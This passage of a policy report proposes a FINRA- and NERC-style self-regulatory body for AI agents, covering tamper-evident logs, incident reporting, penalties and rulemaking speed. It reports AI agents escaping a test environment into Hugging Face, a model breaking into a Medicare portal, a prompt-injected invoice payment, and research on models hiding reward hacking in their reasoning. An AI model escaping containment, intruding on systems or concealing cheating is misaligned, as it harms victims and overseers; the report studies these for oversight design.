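| 09:02:25 | Agent | Asks to pay $4,800 to the new account | Payment held for approval |
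| 09:31:00 | Clerk | Opens the request | Invoice and new account displayed |
| 09:34:40 | Clerk | Notes that she confirmed the account by calling the number on file, and approves | Approved after 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| 09:34:41 | Payment software | Sends the payment | Bank accepts it |
| 15:10:00 | Ortiz | Stops the agent after the real Hill Tools asks for its money | No other payments in progress |

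Before approving the payment, the clerk called the supplier's number on file, but it was a criminal's number that the agent had put there half an hour earlier. The approval still looks excellent on its own because she took nearly four minutes, the payment was under the limit, and she made the call first.

The main failure was letting the agent edit contact details, which made the phone check worthless. An examiner who received only a list of approvals would never have found it. The sample rule also has a loophole. It requires the clerk to use contact details "already on file", and the criminal's number was on file by the time the clerk called. A better rule would require a number that was on file before the invoice arrived, and would stop the agent from changing it without approval.

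### Protecting the log

The manufacturer might be tempted to delete the 09:02:19 entry after the fraud. Software can make the deletion detectable by storing in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one, which is a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. If someone deletes the third entry, the fingerprint in the fourth no longer matches the entry before it.

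A company that controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint. It should therefore send the latest fingerprint to the SRO every hour. The SRO would learn nothing about the company's suppliers from a string of letters and numbers, but it could tell later if anyone had changed the log. This doesn't help if the software never recorded an event, so the examiner should still compare the payments with the bank's records.

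Brokerages already follow a similar SEC rule. They must either store electronic records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or use a system that preserves the original and logs who made changes and when.

An invoice agent's logs are easy to store. If each of 10,000 daily actions takes up 20 kilobytes, a year of logs comes to about 73 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Agents that browse the web or write software can produce far more. Finding the important entries is harder than storing them, so the SRO should specify the log format precisely enough for an examiner to search for, say, every contact detail that changed within a week of a payment.

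Logs also contain private information. An agent at a hospital may read medical records, and a log that times the clerk's approvals monitors her as well as the agent. The company could replace names with codes, as the CAT does, and keep sensitive documents in a separate store that examiners open only when needed. The SRO could also forbid companies from using approval times to reward fast reviewers, since such rewards would encourage the carelessness the log is supposed to reveal.

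When an agent deals with another company, both sides need a shared identifier like R-88. If the manufacturer's agent orders steel from a supplier's agent, each log should contain the same order number, the time and the exact terms. Signed consent records already do some of this for card purchases. Without a common identifier, an examiner may be unable to match the entries in two accurate logs.

### EU duties and FINRA's suggestions

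| | EU AI Act | FINRA's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Binding for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Not binding |
| What to record | Events that help people identify risks, spot major changes and monitor the system | Prompts, outputs, the model version and when the firm used it, and agents' actions |
| Human review | The people who check a match, for remote biometric identification only | Recommends human review, but no particular way to record it |
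| How long to keep it | At least six months, unless other law says otherwise | No period specific to AI |

Article 12 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they record events automatically. Article 19 requires providers to retain the logs they control, and Article 26 gives deployers the same duty. If a third company hosts the logs, the provider and the deployer might each argue that the other controls them, so their contract should specify who does.

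FINRA is more specific about what to keep, but neither source tells a company to record how long a reviewer spent on an approval or what she saw. A company could therefore follow both and still be unable to prove that anyone had read the invoices.

Six months is also too short. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6, 2026, that the company was checking its agents' activity back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). If OpenAI had deleted its logs after six months, it would have had none for roughly the first five months of that period. Three years, the period in the proposed CAT rule, would be a more sensible minimum for agents that move money.

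### What investigators learned about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* recounts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

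Investigators couldn't have counted these agents without detailed records. But records are much less useful for prevention if nobody looks at them in time. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI didn't find out that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR also judged that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring worked, rather than steal the answers. That judgment is harder to verify than a count of messages, because a model's stated reasons may not be its actual reasons.

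### Why a model's reasoning isn't enough

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a log should include this text if the developer makes it available. It can point an examiner toward a problem, but it is weak evidence of what caused an action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints in test questions. When a model used a hint to reach its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Newer models may do better, but an examiner can't assume they do.

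Punishing companies for what their models write could lead the models to hide misconduct. When OpenAI researchers penalized a model for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks, it learned to cheat without mentioning it (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). An SRO should therefore penalize companies for what their agents did and how people supervised them, rather than for suspicious sentences in the agents' reasoning.

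Rerunning an agent is a better way to find the cause of its action than reading its explanation. Suppose an agent paid a forged invoice and wrote that the invoice matched the purchase order, but the email containing the invoice also had a hidden instruction to pay at once. An investigator could run the same model 20 times with the instruction and 20 times without it. If the agent paid 18 times with it and once without it, the instruction was probably the cause. This works only if the log contains the exact email, settings and model version, and if the developer still has that version. The SRO could require developers to keep old versions for as long as their customers must keep logs.

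### The Medicare portal and the cost of late reporting

Good records also don't help outsiders who never hear about them. OpenAI's model broke into the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on June 18, 2026, and OpenAI told the government 84 days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from emails that the government released to parliament:

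| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The model, which OpenAI had asked to research medical spending, breaks into the portal |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| September 11 | The agency's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
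| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

OpenAI found the incident by searching "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so some of the first eight weeks may be excusable. The next four weeks are harder to defend, because the portal stayed online with a weakness that anyone else could have found and used. According to ITPro, OpenAI attributed those weeks to "validating and investigating the facts". If OpenAI had emailed on August 12 and the agency had taken the same five days to respond, the portal would have gone offline on August 17 instead of September 15.

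An organization can also lose evidence when a report comes late. Services Australia's staff searched their own logs to check whether the model had done more than OpenAI described. An organization that kept its logs for only 60 days would already have deleted the relevant ones.

That check was worth doing because OpenAI's account changed. In its first email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. It later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Kwon told the inquiry that it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

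The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. Providers of high-risk systems must usually report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, with shorter deadlines for the worst cases, and they can start with an incomplete report. This requirement probably wouldn't have covered the Medicare breach, which involved an unreleased model and no known serious harm. Piper Alderman notes that a government review in Australia recommended considering mandatory deadlines for reporting misaligned behavior and cyber incidents caused by agents.

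An SRO could require a company to send a short notice to the affected organization and the SRO within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion, followed by a full report within 15 days. The 24 hours have to start with the suspicion, because a company allowed to finish investigating first could delay the notice indefinitely. The notice should name the systems affected and the times of access, so that the affected organization can save its logs.

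Companies may hold back if they expect an early report to be used as evidence against them. Australia's parliamentary committee on AI recommended limits on how the government could use such reports in enforcement, though the government's November plan didn't mention such limits. A reasonable compromise would protect the first notice while still letting an examiner penalize the company for misconduct found in its logs.

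The notice also has to reach someone who will read it soon. An SRO could give every member a verified contact who answers at night and on weekends, instead of relying on a public inbox like the one OpenAI used.

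## Examining members and punishing violations

An agent's log can show that a clerk approved 200 payments in ten minutes, but the log won't change how her company behaves unless somebody reads it and can impose a penalty. FINRA and NERC have both examined members and punished violations for years. Their records show how a case proceeds, but are much weaker evidence of whether penalties improve behavior.

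### From an examination to an appeal

In 2025, FINRA conducted 970 risk-based examinations of firms, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations that began with a specific concern, such as a complaint. If its staff find something serious, the case usually goes as follows:

1. The examiners refer the case to the enforcement department, which offers the firm an introductory meeting and updates it at least every 90 days.
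2. The department shares its findings. If it plans to recommend charges, it can send a "Wells notice", and the firm generally has 30 days to argue against them.
3. The firm settles, usually without admitting or denying the findings, or FINRA files a complaint.
4. A hearing officer and two people who work or have worked in the industry hear a contested case. Either side can appeal to a council of seven industry and eight non-industry members.
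5. The firm can then appeal to the SEC, and after that to a federal court.

*Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program* (Eckert and Paredes, 2026) describes several of these steps, some of which FINRA added recently. FINRA can also close a minor case with a cautionary letter.

Wilson-Davis, a Utah brokerage, took its case to the fifth step. FINRA's appeals council fined the firm $490,000. It also fined one of the firm's supervisors $25,000, suspended him from supervisory work for six months and ordered him to retake his exams, according to FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions October 2025* (2025). He and the firm appealed to the SEC in August 2025.

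On the electric grid, six regional organizations do most of the examining for NERC. A utility can report its own violation, or a regional organization can find it in an audit. Minor violations usually end without a penalty once the utility has fixed the problem. For a serious violation, the regional organization proposes a penalty, which the utility can accept, negotiate or contest at a hearing. The utility can appeal to NERC, then to FERC, and finally to a court.

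Utilities report most of the known violations themselves, partly because this earns them a lower penalty. The reduction has to be large to encourage reporting. Suppose an AI company faces a $200,000 fine for a violation, and an examiner has a one-in-four chance of finding it. The company's expected fine if it stays silent is $50,000, so if it cares only about money, it will report only if the reduced fine is below that. A reduced fine of $45,000 would weaken deterrence only slightly, and the SRO would learn about every violation the company noticed. The SRO would still need examiners to find the violations the company missed.

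### How NERC and FINRA choose a penalty

To set a fine, NERC starts with the risk factor and severity level written into each standard. In the base penalty table NERC adopted when fines began, the range for a moderate violation of a medium-risk requirement is $4,000 to $100,000. That range would apply to the utility in the earlier example that skipped 8 percent of its tree inspections. If an SRO for AI agents used the same table, the manufacturer that skipped 12 of 200 required approvals would face a base range of $20,000 to $1 million, because it severely violated a high-risk requirement.

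NERC and the regional organizations then adjust the amount. Certrec describes a case in which SERC, the regional organization for the southeast, raised a penalty because the company's fix for an earlier violation had failed to catch the new one. SERC also gave the company credit for cooperating. The legal maximum is now $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*.

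FINRA leaves more to judgment. Its *Sanction Guidelines* suggest sanctions for common violations and list factors that call for heavier or lighter ones, but don't set automatic penalties. In 2022 FINRA removed the $310,000 ceiling on its recommended fines for midsize and large firms, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra sanctions reform means larger firms could see tougher penalties* (2022). It had often imposed fines above that ceiling. An earlier version of the guidelines, FINRA's *General Principles Applicable to all Sanction Determinations*, said that a sanction should be "more than a cost of doing business".

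NERC's approach would suit the few fixed requirements in the sample rule for invoice agents, because an examiner can count missed approvals. FINRA's would work better for duties whose violations are harder to count, such as giving reviewers enough time.

### What the totals show

The figures for 2020 to 2024 come from FINRA's *Key Statistics*, and most of those for 2025 come from its annual report. Fines include profits that FINRA made violators give up, while restitution goes to the customers they harmed.

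| Year | New disciplinary actions | Fines ($ million) | Restitution ($ million) | Individuals barred | Firms expelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 808 | 60.7 | 25.2 | 246 | 2 |
| 2021 | 782 | 97.9 | 47.0 | 269 | 1 |
| 2022 | 743 | 64.4 | 26.2 | 227 | 7 |
| 2023 | 610 | 103.2 | 7.5 | 178 | 5 |
| 2024 | 730 | 75.6 | 24.0 | 182 | 4 |
| 2025 | About 625 | 77.6 | 17.1 | 187 | 1 |

The number of actions in 2025 is an estimate based on the 14.4 percent fall reported in Ascent RegTech's *FINRA Progress Report* (2026). The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently, found a 22 percent fall, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). The fines for 2025 aren't quite comparable with the earlier ones, because the annual report implies a 2024 total of about $66 million instead of $75.6 million.

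A few large cases can also dominate a year's total. FINRA fined the brokerage Robinhood $26 million in March 2025, a third of all its fines that year. If FINRA had settled that case three months earlier, its fines would have appeared to fall sharply in 2025.

Fewer cases could mean that brokerages are behaving better. Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* suggests other explanations, including a strong stock market, which leads to fewer complaints, and a preference for fixing problems without punishment. Having fewer firms to punish could explain only part of the decline, since membership fell 6 percent between 2021 and 2025, from 3,394 firms to 3,184, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026), while disciplinary actions fell by about 20 percent.

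FINRA may also be looking less hard for violations. Its staff shrank from about 4,200 to 3,700 during 2025, and Ascent RegTech reports that FINRA moved some firms from a four-year examination cycle to a six-year one. FINRA might have found more efficient ways to catch violations, but the totals don't show whether it did or whether its policing weakened.

Researchers have no good control group because nearly every American brokerage that serves the public belongs to FINRA. FINRA could have created one by choosing at random which eligible firms moved to the six-year examination cycle. If those firms later had more customer complaints than the others, the longer gap between examinations would be the likely cause. An SRO for AI agents could assign examination schedules at random from the start.

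Eckert and Paredes call the usual enforcement statistics an "imperfect indication" of success. They are right, but their own review can't settle whether enforcement succeeds, because it relied on meetings and their judgment rather than an analysis of cases. Some of their proposals would help firms defend themselves, such as a time limit on cases and a forum for challenging FINRA's requests for information, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *FINRA Report Urges Stronger Due Process and Transparency*. An SRO for AI agents that created such a forum should require companies to preserve their logs during a challenge. Otherwise, a company could prolong the challenge until the logs were old enough to delete.

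### Violations on the grid

NERC's figures are just as hard to interpret. RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* reports that five of its cybersecurity standards accounted for more than 800 violations that year, while the most frequently broken operations and planning standard accounted for 89. In the western region, companies' reports of their own cybersecurity violations have risen 50 percent in four years. WECC's *Oversight Trends Update* (2026) notes that many factors affect these reports, including the strength of companies' internal controls. A company that starts checking its computers properly may therefore report more violations while becoming safer.

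The two best-known grid penalties are much larger than most. In 2009, Florida Power and Light agreed to pay $25 million after a 2008 blackout, including $5 million for improvements to its own system. In 2019, a utility accepted a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of cybersecurity standards. NERC withheld the utility's name, but news reports identified it as Duke Energy, which earned $10 million in revenue in less than four hours. More recently, Georgia Power agreed to pay $175,000, according to RTO Insider's *PRC-023-6* (2026). That is about a ninth of the maximum for one violation on one day.

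FERC staff audit some utilities directly rather than relying entirely on what utilities and NERC tell them. In 2025, they found that most cybersecurity procedures met the standards but some potential violations remained, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*. McMillan's *NERC Annual Compliance Report Highlights* reports that FERC and NERC staff also rechecked 32 of 173 cases that had gone through a lighter process for lower-risk violations. A supervising agency for AI agents could similarly recheck a random sample of the SRO's closed cases, including those where examiners found nothing wrong.

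### Brokers who break the rules again

In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used BrokerCheck to follow all brokers and advisers registered in the United States from 2005 to 2015, about 1.2 million people. Their definition of misconduct included settled customer disputes, regulatory penalties and dismissals after allegations.

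About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year. The firms that hired them tended to have more misconduct already.

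The study is good evidence that past misconduct predicts future misconduct, and that advisers who are fired often stay in the industry. It doesn't show how much FINRA's penalties help, because it had no comparable group of advisers outside FINRA's oversight. A settled dispute also doesn't prove that the adviser did anything wrong.

BrokerCheck is also incomplete, because brokers can ask to have customer complaints erased. *Deleting Misconduct*, a 2021 paper by Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob, found that brokers who had succeeded in erasing a complaint were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. Some of the erased complaints were surely false, but on average they contained information that customers could have used. In 2023 FINRA made erasure harder by requiring a unanimous decision from three randomly selected arbitrators.

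A company that loses access to one provider's agents for poor supervision might sign up with a less careful provider. An SRO for AI agents should therefore keep a shared register of serious violations. It should mark disputed entries instead of deleting them.

### Madoff, Stanford and missed warnings

FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage but didn't discover his fraud, which collapsed in December 2008. His customers' statements showed about $65 billion that didn't exist. In February 2009, the SEC accused Allen Stanford of a fraud of about $8 billion. He had carried it out by selling certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua through a brokerage that FINRA oversaw.

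A committee appointed by FINRA's board to investigate reported in 2009 that FINRA's predecessor had received credible warnings about Stanford's certificates from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Staff had worried that the certificates weren't legally securities and so were outside their authority. In 2007 FINRA fined Stanford's brokerage $10,000 for misleading marketing of the certificates, a trivial amount compared with what he was stealing.

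In Madoff's case, the committee noted that FINRA had no authority over investment advisers, and his fraud was in the advisory part of his business. But it found that examiners had seen facts they should have pursued, in hindsight. Madoff had once chaired the Nasdaq stock market, which may have made him seem less suspicious.

Examiners of AI agents could face the same limits on their authority. Suppose an examiner who covers payments notices that the manufacturer's agent is also emailing customers' medical records. He should have a duty to tell the right regulator, even if his own SRO can't act. He should also check the company's records against someone else's, since Madoff could print false statements but couldn't make the securities depository's records match them.

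Government auditors have found problems too. In 2012, the Government Accountability Office reported that the SEC had focused on FINRA's regulatory work and paid little attention to matters such as FINRA's governance and executive pay. The Department of Energy's inspector general reported in 2011 that the grid's cybersecurity standards lacked common safeguards, such as strict password requirements, so a utility could comply fully and still be easy to hack.

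### When is a fine too small to matter?

Under the compliance condition, a company that cares only about money keeps supervising if the expected penalty and its other losses add up to more than it would save by stopping. Suppose a large AI company with $50 billion in annual revenue could save $100 million a year by not supervising its agents, but would lose $40 million in other ways, such as from accidents and departing customers. The expected penalty must then exceed $60 million. If the SRO catches one violation in four, the penalty itself must exceed $240 million.

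| Penalty | Amount | Expected cost with a one-in-four chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Utility's cybersecurity settlement, 2019 | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| Florida Power and Light, 2009 | $25 million | $6.3 million |
| All of FINRA's fines in 2025 combined | $77.6 million | $19.4 million |
| The grid's daily maximum for one violation, charged for a year | $578 million | $145 million |

Only the last penalty would be enough. Even a fine as large as all of FINRA's 2025 fines combined would be too small, because the company would have only a one-in-four chance of paying it. The daily maximum would work if the SRO charged it for at least 152 days, but actual grid penalties are usually far below the maximum.

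If the SRO caught every violation, a $77.6 million fine would be enough to deter the company, though $25 million still wouldn't. The law could also tie fines to revenue, as the EU's AI Act does, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue for breaking its main duties on high-risk systems. For this company, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, which would deter it even if regulators caught only one violation in 20.

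Much smaller fines could deter the manufacturer. Supervising its invoice agent costs $60,000 a year. If neglecting supervision led to $20,000 in other losses, the manufacturer would still save $40,000, so if examiners catch one violation in four, the fine has to exceed $160,000. A $50,000 fine would be too small, but a $175,000 fine like Georgia Power's would be just enough.

These calculations leave out embarrassment and managers' consciences, which can both matter a lot. They also assume that companies know their chance of being caught, but a company that has never met an examiner may guess that the chance is close to zero.

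### Sanctions other than fines

Suspending some of an agent's permissions can stop the harm as well as punish the company. After the manufacturer skipped 12 approvals, the SRO could stop its agent from paying any new account until the company fixed its approval process. Employees would make those payments in the meantime, so suppliers would still get their money.

A suspension can also cost a large developer more than all of FINRA's fines in 2025 combined. If the AI company earned $5 billion a year in profit from its agents, an 18-day ban on selling them would cost it almost $250 million. But the ban would hurt customers who had done nothing wrong, such as hospitals that use the agents for scheduling, so the SRO should usually suspend only the permission that caused the trouble or stop the company from signing new customers.

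A milder option is to require more review. The larger company in the earlier example checks a random 1 percent of the 9,800 daily actions that need no approval, which takes nearly five hours. If the SRO raised this to 3 percent, the checks would take three reviewers almost 15 hours in total. The extra work would give the company a good reason to fix its agent, and the extra checks would give the SRO better evidence of whether it had done so. The added reviewers could still approve everything without reading it, so the SRO should send them false requests too.

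Barring individuals suits cases where people falsify approvals or order others to approve payments without reading them. It is a poor response to an overworked clerk's mistakes, because her employer can replace her with someone equally overworked. A bar also works only if other employers check for it, as Egan, Matvos and Seru's findings on rehired advisers suggest.

Exclusion from the market should be rare. FINRA expelled only 20 firms from 2020 through 2025. Excluding the manufacturer would mean banning it from using payment agents at all, which makes sense if it has deleted logs or repeatedly ignored smaller penalties.

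An SRO shouldn't profit from the fines it collects. According to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, FINRA budgets as if it will collect no fines and doesn't base staff pay on them. It does spend the money on approved projects, such as training and better examination software. An SRO for AI agents could avoid even this indirect incentive to impose fines by sending the money to the Treasury.

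### Would it punish its largest funder?

FINRA can lose almost any one of its 3,184 members without much effect on its budget. Suppose an SRO for AI has six members and a budget of $100 million, and the largest member pays 40 percent of it. If the SRO expelled that member, it would have to find $40 million elsewhere or dismiss many of its staff. The member wouldn't need to threaten anyone, because everyone at the SRO would know this.

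Large brokerages may already have an advantage at FINRA. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire as actions against firms* (2026) reports that executives at small firms have complained privately for years that FINRA targets them because they lack the resources or influence to fight back. These executives have a stake in the matter, and small firms might break more rules because they can afford fewer compliance staff.

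On the other hand, FINRA ordered Robinhood to pay about $70 million in 2021, and NERC's biggest penalties fell on big utilities. FERC also took part in the Florida case. NERC's job is easier in one respect because electricity customers ultimately pay its costs, so it doesn't depend on any utility's goodwill. Thomas's proposed charge on computing power would give an AI body some of the same protection.

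Impartial hearings would be harder to arrange. FINRA can usually find two industry panelists with no connection to the accused firm, but in an SRO with six members, most candidates would work for a rival or have once worked for the accused. A rival's employee might be too harsh, or might be lenient because they expected their own firm to be accused next. The SRO should use outside judges for these cases, with engineers as expert witnesses.

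The supervising agency should also be able to bring a case itself. The law could require the SRO to send the agency every serious finding against a member that provides more than, say, 10 percent of the SRO's funding, even when the SRO recommends no penalty. The SRO's staff could still favor that member by examining it less thoroughly, so the agency should conduct some examinations of that member too.

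## Updating the rules as agents change

If agents start making mistakes that reviewers can't catch, or criminals invent a new kind of forged invoice, an SRO will have to change its rules. Supporters often claim it could do this faster than a government agency. Thomas calls speed a key advantage of SROs. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion piece by Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, argues that AI can change faster than conventional rulemaking. Neither gives figures for how long SROs take, and the records of FINRA and NERC suggest their advantage is smaller than supporters imply.

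### How long a FINRA rule takes

FINRA's staff first draft a proposal, estimate its economic effects and usually show it to several committees. The board can then ask the public for comments, typically for one to two months, according to FINRA. FINRA has lengthened its default comment period from 45 to 60 days. If the proposal changes substantially, it goes back to the board.

The statutory deadlines start only after FINRA files the rule with the SEC. Under the U.S. Code, the SEC has 45 days from publication to approve the rule, reject it or open proceedings, and can extend that by another 45. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. If the SEC misses its deadline, the law treats the rule as approved. Learn Laws' *SEC Deems Approved Rule Changes from Multiple Exchanges* (2025) reports that changes from 14 SROs took effect this way in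 October and November 2025.

If FINRA proposed a rule on AI agents, with 60 days for public comments, 45 days for the SEC's decision and 30 days' notice to firms, these steps would take four and a half months. They would take about 11 months if the SEC used the full 240 days it is allowed. Neither figure includes drafting the rule or answering comments, which can take longer than all the other steps combined. For example, FINRA asked for comments on its day-trading rules in late 2024. Its board approved a replacement in September 2025, and FINRA then still had to file it with the SEC.

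Some rule changes, including new fees and interpretations of existing rules, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* lists a November 2026 change on overnight price limits that took effect this way. A new duty to approve payments probably wouldn't qualify for immediate effect, but an interpretation of what counts as a "new bank account" might.

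### How long a NERC standard takes

A NERC standard has to win a vote of the industry before it reaches the government. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025) describes the process, which NERC is now revising:

1. Anyone can request a standard. A committee decides whether to accept the request and collects comments for 30 days.
2. The committee appoints a team of industry volunteers to write a draft.
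3. The industry comments on the draft and votes in groups, such as transmission owners and electricity users. The draft needs a weighted majority of two-thirds.
4. If the draft fails, the team answers the comments, revises it and holds another vote.
5. After a final vote, NERC's board adopts the standard and sends it to FERC. Companies usually get time to prepare once FERC approves it.

The first comment and voting period lasts 45 days, later ones last at least 30 days unless the committee grants a waiver, and the final vote lasts 10 days. A project with three rounds before its final vote would spend at least 145 days collecting comments and votes, including the 30 days for the original request. The remaining time is spent writing, answering comments and finding volunteers. Replacing a team member who quits can take two or three months.

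The standards that followed the February 2021 freeze in Texas took much longer. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025) gives most of the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Freezing weather causes the blackouts |
| November 2021 | FERC staff publish a report with 28 recommendations |
| October 2022 | NERC files a standard on preparing power plants for extreme cold |
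| February 2023 | FERC approves it but orders changes |
| February 2024 | NERC files a second version |
| June 2024 | FERC approves it and orders more changes within nine months |
| April 2025 | NERC files a third version |
| October 2025 | The third version takes effect |

FERC approved the first version two years after the storm, and the third took effect more than two and a half years later. FERC also approved some broader emergency standards in August 2021, but NERC had filed those before the report came out.

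Part of the delay came from vague wording. Earlier versions let power plant owners decline some protections on grounds such as "unreasonable cost", which is hard for an examiner to check. The third version removed this phrase and listed the acceptable reasons. Owners can still have 24 months to repair existing protection against freezing and 48 months to install new protection. A company could change its invoice agent's software much faster, so the grid's timetable overstates how long companies would need to adapt their agents.

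NERC has tried to write standards faster, with little success so far. In 2023 it shortened some comment periods and let popular standards skip the final vote. *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation Regarding 2023 Revisions* (2025) found that these changes cut 45 of 819 days from additional comment periods and 10 of 489 days from final votes, but did not significantly reduce the total time to write a standard. However, only 12 projects finished during the evaluation, and NERC had already shortened the comment periods for half of them to meet FERC deadlines.

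One change seems to have backfired. NERC clarified when its committee could use a quicker comment period for new requests. Before the clarification, the committee had chosen the slower period for three of 16 requests that NERC thought suitable for the quicker one. Afterwards, it chose the slower period for five of six such requests.

In February 2026, NERC's board accepted a more ambitious plan, with twice-yearly reviews of which standards to write and a faster process for urgent ones. Mitchell (2026), in *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*, reports that NERC was collecting comments on the necessary rule changes until June 17. NERC began looking for ways to speed up its process in February 2022, so the reform had already taken more than four years.

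### Are government agencies slower?

Government agencies can be slow to write rules. The Government Accountability Office examined 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from one year to almost 14.

An SRO isn't always faster than a government regulator at making rules. The SEC proposed its market access rule for trading firms in January 2010 and adopted it that November, while FINRA's requirement for algorithm designers to register took effect 28 months after its board announced it. These durations start and end at different stages, so they don't show that the SEC is generally faster.

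Europe has also been slow to write technical standards for AI. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the shortage of standards was one reason the EU postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems. Like NERC, both bodies rely heavily on volunteers and try to reach a consensus.

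A deadline and a recent disaster seem to affect how quickly a rule is written at least as much as who writes it. After the attack on a California substation, NERC met FERC's 90-day deadline for a physical security standard. An SRO for AI agents might be equally quick after a serious accident, but an ordinary update could easily take two years.

### How quickly are agents improving?

METR tracks AI progress with a measure called the time horizon. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating task length to a model's chance of success. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish them in ten minutes.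 It will usually do better on shorter tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes. METR later estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that horizons were doubling roughly every four months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, based on the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time.

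If horizons kept doubling every four months, they would double six times, becoming 64 times as long, in the 24 months it took to write and approve a rule. An agent that could do one-hour tasks when work on the rule began could do 64-hour tasks, about eight working days, by the time the rule was approved.

This result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's January estimate of an 89-day doubling time since 2024 would give almost a 300-fold increase in two years, while the seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025 would give about an 11-fold increase. METR also warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so its time horizons can't confirm that the trend continued through the rest of the year.

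### Why supervision needn't grow 64-fold

The number of approvals depends on how many payments go to new accounts, so a 64-fold longer time horizon doesn't mean the manufacturer needs 64 times as many clerks. It still receives 400 invoices a day, and each one that takes a person five minutes to process now will still take five minutes when the agent improves.

A better agent may need less supervision. If the old agent makes a mistake on one invoice in 100 and the new one on one in 1,000, the manufacturer can expect two mistakes a week instead of 20.

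But the manufacturer might respond by giving the agent harder work, such as negotiating contracts with suppliers. A bad contract can cost far more than a bad payment, and a clerk who is good at matching invoices may not recognize a bad contract. The mistakes a more capable agent still makes may also be harder to spot, and the agent could find ways around its controls, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The manufacturer may therefore need a different kind of supervision, and nobody can calculate from a time horizon how much it needs.

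The time horizon is also a poor measure of reliability. Most businesses would not let an agent pay invoices if it got half of them wrong. They need to know how often it fails on their own invoices, which they can find out by checking a sample.

### Ways to update rules faster

The supervisor's test would still cover the same four skills, but the SRO's staff would replace the planted errors. An SRO could structure its other rules the same way, putting lasting duties in the main rule and details in a technical annex that staff revise every six months.

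The agency would still have to approve any binding change to the annex. A short statutory deadline, such as 30 days, could speed up approval, but companies would have less time to object. The SRO might also put controversial requirements in the annex to avoid a longer debate. The statute could prevent this by letting the annex change how companies test or record something, but not which companies the rule covers or which actions need approval.

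Alerts are faster still. NERC alerts the industry to new dangers, and companies must report how they responded to the more serious alerts. In May 2023, before its new cold weather standard took effect, NERC used its highest level of alert to recommend winter preparations. But companies don't have to follow an alert's recommendations, and people will stop reading alerts if an SRO sends too many.

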